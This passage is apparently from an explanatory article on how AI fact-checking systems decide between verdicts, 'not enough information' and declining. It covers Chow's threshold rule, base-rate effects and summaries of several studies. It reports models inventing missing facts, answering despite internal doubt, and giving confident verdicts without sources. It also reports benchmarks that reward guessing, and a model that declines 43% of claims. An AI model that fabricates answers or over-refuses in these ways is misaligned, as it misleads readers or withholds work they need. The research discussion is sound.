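The expected loss from saying "false" is 0.15 × 10 + 0.40 × 5 = 3.5. Saying "not settled" is a mistake only if the evidence settles the claim, so its expected loss is 0.60 × 2 = 1.2. "Not settled" therefore has the lowest expected loss, even though "refuted" is the most likely label.

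The best action changes as refutation becomes more probable. If the other two probabilities keep their ratio of 3 to 8, saying "not settled" is best until the probability of refutation reaches about 0.66. Asking a person is best from there to about 0.76, and saying "false" is best above that.

The upper limit is an example of a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970 for pattern-recognition systems. Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs w and declining costs d. A system that is right with probability p then has an expected cost of (1 − p)w if it answers, so it should decline whenever

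p < 1 − d/w

In the example, a wrong "false" verdict has an average loss of 6.36 (3/11 × 10 + 8/11 × 5), and a human check has a loss of 1.5. The threshold is therefore 1 − 1.5/6.36 = 0.76.

Chow's rule assigns declining the same penalty whatever the truth is. That fits a referral to a person but not the verdict "not enough information" (NEI), which is a claim about the evidence and can be wrong. A verifier therefore needs both options. It should answer NEI when it is confident that the evidence is insufficient, and decline when it can't tell which verdict is right.

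The rule also needs calibrated probabilities. For example, about 80% of the verdicts given a probability of 0.8 should be correct. The three models that wrongly called the face-mask claim refuted had a mean confidence of 0.96, so a threshold of 0.76 would not have blocked those verdicts.

### When few claims are refuted

In the earlier scoring example, verifier A's refutations became much less reliable when the evidence refuted few of the claims, and the same can happen with real models. The next table applies the average error rates of the seven models in *When Citations Mislead?* to a hypothetical set of 10,000 claims.

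| Verdict | Supported (6,000) | Refuted (500) | NEI (3,500) | Total | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 5,868 | 21 | 539 | 6,428 | 9% |
| Refuted | 120 | 472 | 189 | 781 | 40% |
| NEI | 12 | 7 | 2,772 | 2,791 | 1% |

Of about 780 "refuted" verdicts, 309 (about 40%) are wrong. On the benchmark, where half the claims are refuted rather than 5%, the same error rates make about 4% of these verdicts wrong.

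With the costs from the previous example, publishing all 781 corrections unchecked would cost 120 × 10 + 189 × 5 = 2,145. Having a person check them first would reduce the cost to about 1,170, assuming the person makes no mistakes. The person would check less than 8% of the stream.

A better verifier can reverse that conclusion. Suppose it wrongly refutes 1% of NEI claims, about the rate for Gemini 3 Flash, wrongly refutes no supported claims and catches 480 of the 500 refuted ones. Then 35 of its 515 corrections are wrong. Averaged over all 515, these errors cost 0.34 per correction, well below the 1.5 for a human check. Whether to check every correction therefore depends on the system's error rates and the share of claims in each class.

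### Searching again

When the verdict is NEI, the next search should look for the missing fact instead of repeating the claim. Google Research's *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* gives the example of a question about a project's server specifications. The first search finds only the server's ID, and a second search has to look up that ID in another database.

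In *Knowing What's Missing*, Jain and Garimella (2025) tested a way to identify missing information. A small language model reads a question and a text five times and each time describes what is missing. A program picks the description most similar to the others, and GPT-4o checks whether that information is absent from the text. If GPT-4o finds it, the system judges the text sufficient.

On nine of eleven datasets, this was more accurate than asking GPT-4o directly whether the text was sufficient. Accuracy on questions about BBC news rose from 63.9% to 78.8%. But on FaithEval, where every text lacks the answer, it fell from 78.1% to 57.6%, so the system accepted about 42% of the insufficient texts. One possible reason is that GPT-4o could count a reasonable inference as finding the information. A verifier with this fault would stop searching too early and might give a decisive verdict on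 text that only almost settles the claim.

A system also needs a rule for searches that return nothing. In *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports* (Yao, Sun and Xue, 2025), GPT-4o judged 697 claims from news stories it had written from prompts with deliberate errors. The search engine returned no results for 114 of the claims, but GPT-4o gave a verdict on 74 of them.

Of those 74 verdicts, 64 were right, though six of them came with wrong reasoning. The prompt introduced a list of search results but left it empty, which Yao and colleagues suggest led the model to guess that the claim was false. That guess is often right here because about three quarters of all the claims were false, but it gives the reader a verdict without a source. A simple fix is to have the program, rather than the model, return NEI when a search finds nothing, unless the source searched has complete coverage.

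Search also caused errors in the full set of 697 claims. The share without a verdict fell from 45% to 16%, and the share with a correct verdict and no faulty reasoning rose from 49% to 69%, but wrong verdicts rose from 4.7% to 13%. Of the 165 true claims, GPT-4o called 4 false without search and 24 with it, so a publisher that corrected every claim marked false would have wrongly corrected six times as many true claims with search.

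### Whether models decline when they should

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied how models answer questions when the retrieved text is inadequate. They call a text sufficient if it contains everything needed for a definite answer, even if that answer is false. In fact verification, sufficient evidence would lead to a verdict of supported or refuted.

Models declined to answer less often when they received retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without the text and 52% with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro's share fell from 100% to 18.6%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this drop is appropriate, because the text often contained the answer. But the models also gave many wrong answers when the text was insufficient.

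After fine-tuning on examples with the answer "I don't know", the models still gave wrong answers more often than they declined. Joren and colleagues got better results from a separate control, which combined the answering model's confidence with another model's judgement of whether the text was sufficient, and withheld answers with a low combined score. Among the answers given, the share that were correct rose by up to about 10%, depending on the model and dataset. The method applies Chow's rule with a better estimate of p.

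*AbstentionBench* covers many other reasons to decline. One of its questions is how much prednisone to give a dog that needs 5 mg per kilogram, but the dog's weight is not given. Two models with extra training in reasoning declined 24% less often, on average, than the models they came from. They often invented the missing information or gave a definite answer despite doubts in their reasoning. Longer reasoning generally made this worse. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but fail to act on the distinction.

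These models are old, and the 24% figure doesn't transfer directly to fact verification, because a verifier can choose NEI as a verdict, while a chatbot has to say, without being given that option, that it can't answer. In the CROWN-QA tests, step-by-step reasoning combined with a clear rule produced fewer wrong "no" answers than a plain prompt in all three models.

Part of the cause may be how developers score models. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, points out that four widely used benchmarks give no credit for declining. A random guess on a question with four options earns 0.25 points on average, so guessing scores better than declining. These benchmarks penalize declining as much as a wrong answer, so Chow's threshold is 1 − 1 = 0 and a model should always answer. Ravikumar proposes scoring correct, wrong and declined answers separately.

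### Risk and coverage on scientific claims

In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) measured how much declining helps when a system checks scientific claims. A language model splits each claim into conditions, and an NLI model compares each condition with the evidence. Fixed rules turn the results into a verdict and a confidence score, and the system declines to give a verdict if the score is low. NEI is one of the possible verdicts, so returning it doesn't count as declining.

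*Coverage* is the share of claims on which the system gives a verdict, and *risk* is the share of those verdicts that are wrong. The table shows risk on SciFact for all six language models, and on PubMedQA (yes/no/maybe questions about biomedical abstracts) for the most and least accurate of them. The values at full coverage are 1 minus the published accuracy.

| Test | Full coverage | 90% coverage | 80% coverage |
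|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact, six models | 0.60 to 0.61 | 0.55 to 0.56 | 0.50 to 0.51 |
| PubMedQA, Flan-T5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| PubMedQA, GPT-5.2 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.66 |

The SciFact claims in this test all seem to have been NEI (not enough information), because a variant of the system that skipped the comparison with the evidence and defaulted to NEI was 100% accurate. The risk at full coverage therefore means that the system gave a decisive verdict on about 60% of these claims, even though the evidence left them open.

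Withholding the least confident fifth of verdicts reduced the errors from about 60 to about 40 per 100 claims, so nearly all the withheld verdicts were wrong. The confidence score identified errors well, but half of the remaining verdicts were still wrong. The test had no refuted claims, so it didn't measure how many correct refutations the same threshold would withhold.

On PubMedQA, withholding a tenth or a fifth of the answers raised the error rate among the remaining answers for all six models, because the withheld answers were right more often than the rest. Abdaljalil and colleagues conclude that declining reduces error substantially on both datasets, but their PubMedQA figures contradict this at these levels of coverage.

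They also conclude that declining matters more than the choice of language model. The experiment is weak evidence for this, because the language models only prepared the conditions and the same NLI model judged the evidence every time.

### What readers take from the answer

Even a correct refutation can fail if its wording is unclear. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), 300 English, German and Chinese speakers read language models' replies to a student who repeated a false statement and asked for study resources. The participants rated the statement's accuracy before and after reading each reply.

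Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutations reliably moved beliefs in the right direction. After an explicit refutation, 46.7% of ratings in English and 43.8% in German described the false statement as inaccurate. After an indirect objection, such as calling the statement an oversimplification, about 29% did in each language.

Chinese speakers responded differently. Their beliefs changed significantly only when the reply first affirmed the statement and then objected indirectly. The three groups also differed in education, so language may not explain the difference.

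A reader can therefore mistake a hedged refutation for an open question, even when the model judged the evidence correctly. The objection was also easy to miss, because replies to this kind of request averaged about 47 lines and only two or three of those lines contained any objection. A verifier's reply should put the correction and its source in the first sentence, as in "This is false because the museum opened in 1938, according to its annual report."

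An "unsure" verdict can mislead readers too. In an experiment published in 2024, DeVerna and colleagues showed people political headlines with fact-checks by a language model. The fact-checks increased people's belief in false headlines when the model was unsure about them, and reduced their belief in true headlines that the model wrongly called false.

Perhaps some readers took "unsure" to mean that the checker had looked for problems and found none. A more specific message might prevent this, such as "We searched the museum's website and two newspaper archives and found no opening date, so this claim remains unconfirmed." The experiment didn't test such wording, so a publisher should try it on readers first.

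### The cost of declining too often

Abdaljalil and colleagues assume that declining carries no penalty. Chow's threshold is then 1, so a system should answer only when it is certain. They avoid this result by fixing how many claims the system must answer. In practice, declining takes a reviewer's time or leaves a false claim uncorrected.

Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025), in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, compared five models on fact-checked claims in 30 languages. GPT-4o was the most accurate, at 73.3%, but declined to classify 43% of the claims. Llama 3.1 8B was 62.7% accurate and declined 10.4%. If both accuracies cover only the claims that the model classified, the results per 100 claims are:

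| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 | 15 | 43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56 | 33 | 10 |

GPT-4o made 18 fewer errors but declined about 33 more claims. It is the better choice only if a wrong verdict is more than about 1.8 times as harmful as declining. That is likely for published corrections but less likely for a first screening, where a person will read the claims anyway.

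Making a system decline more often can also add unnecessary "not enough information" (NEI) verdicts. One method in *MiniVer-V* gives Claude Sonnet 4 evidence about a video one piece at a time until the model judges the evidence sufficient. When the evidence ran out first, one version still prompted the model for a verdict and another automatically answered "insufficient". The automatic answer raised the share of insufficient cases recognised from 20% to 39%.

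The published rates imply that this version gave 25 more "insufficient" verdicts, 11 of them correct. In total, 38 of its 61 "insufficient" verdicts were on claims the annotators had been able to settle. Another method, which gave the model only the three most relevant pieces of evidence, recognised more of the insufficient cases (52.5%) but only a third of the refuted claims.

Joren and colleagues give another reason not to decline whenever the text is insufficient. The larger models in their study still answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly, through memory, inference or luck. Always declining would withhold those answers from someone who wants the best available guess. A fact-checker who has to cite a source would lose much less, because the text didn't establish those answers.
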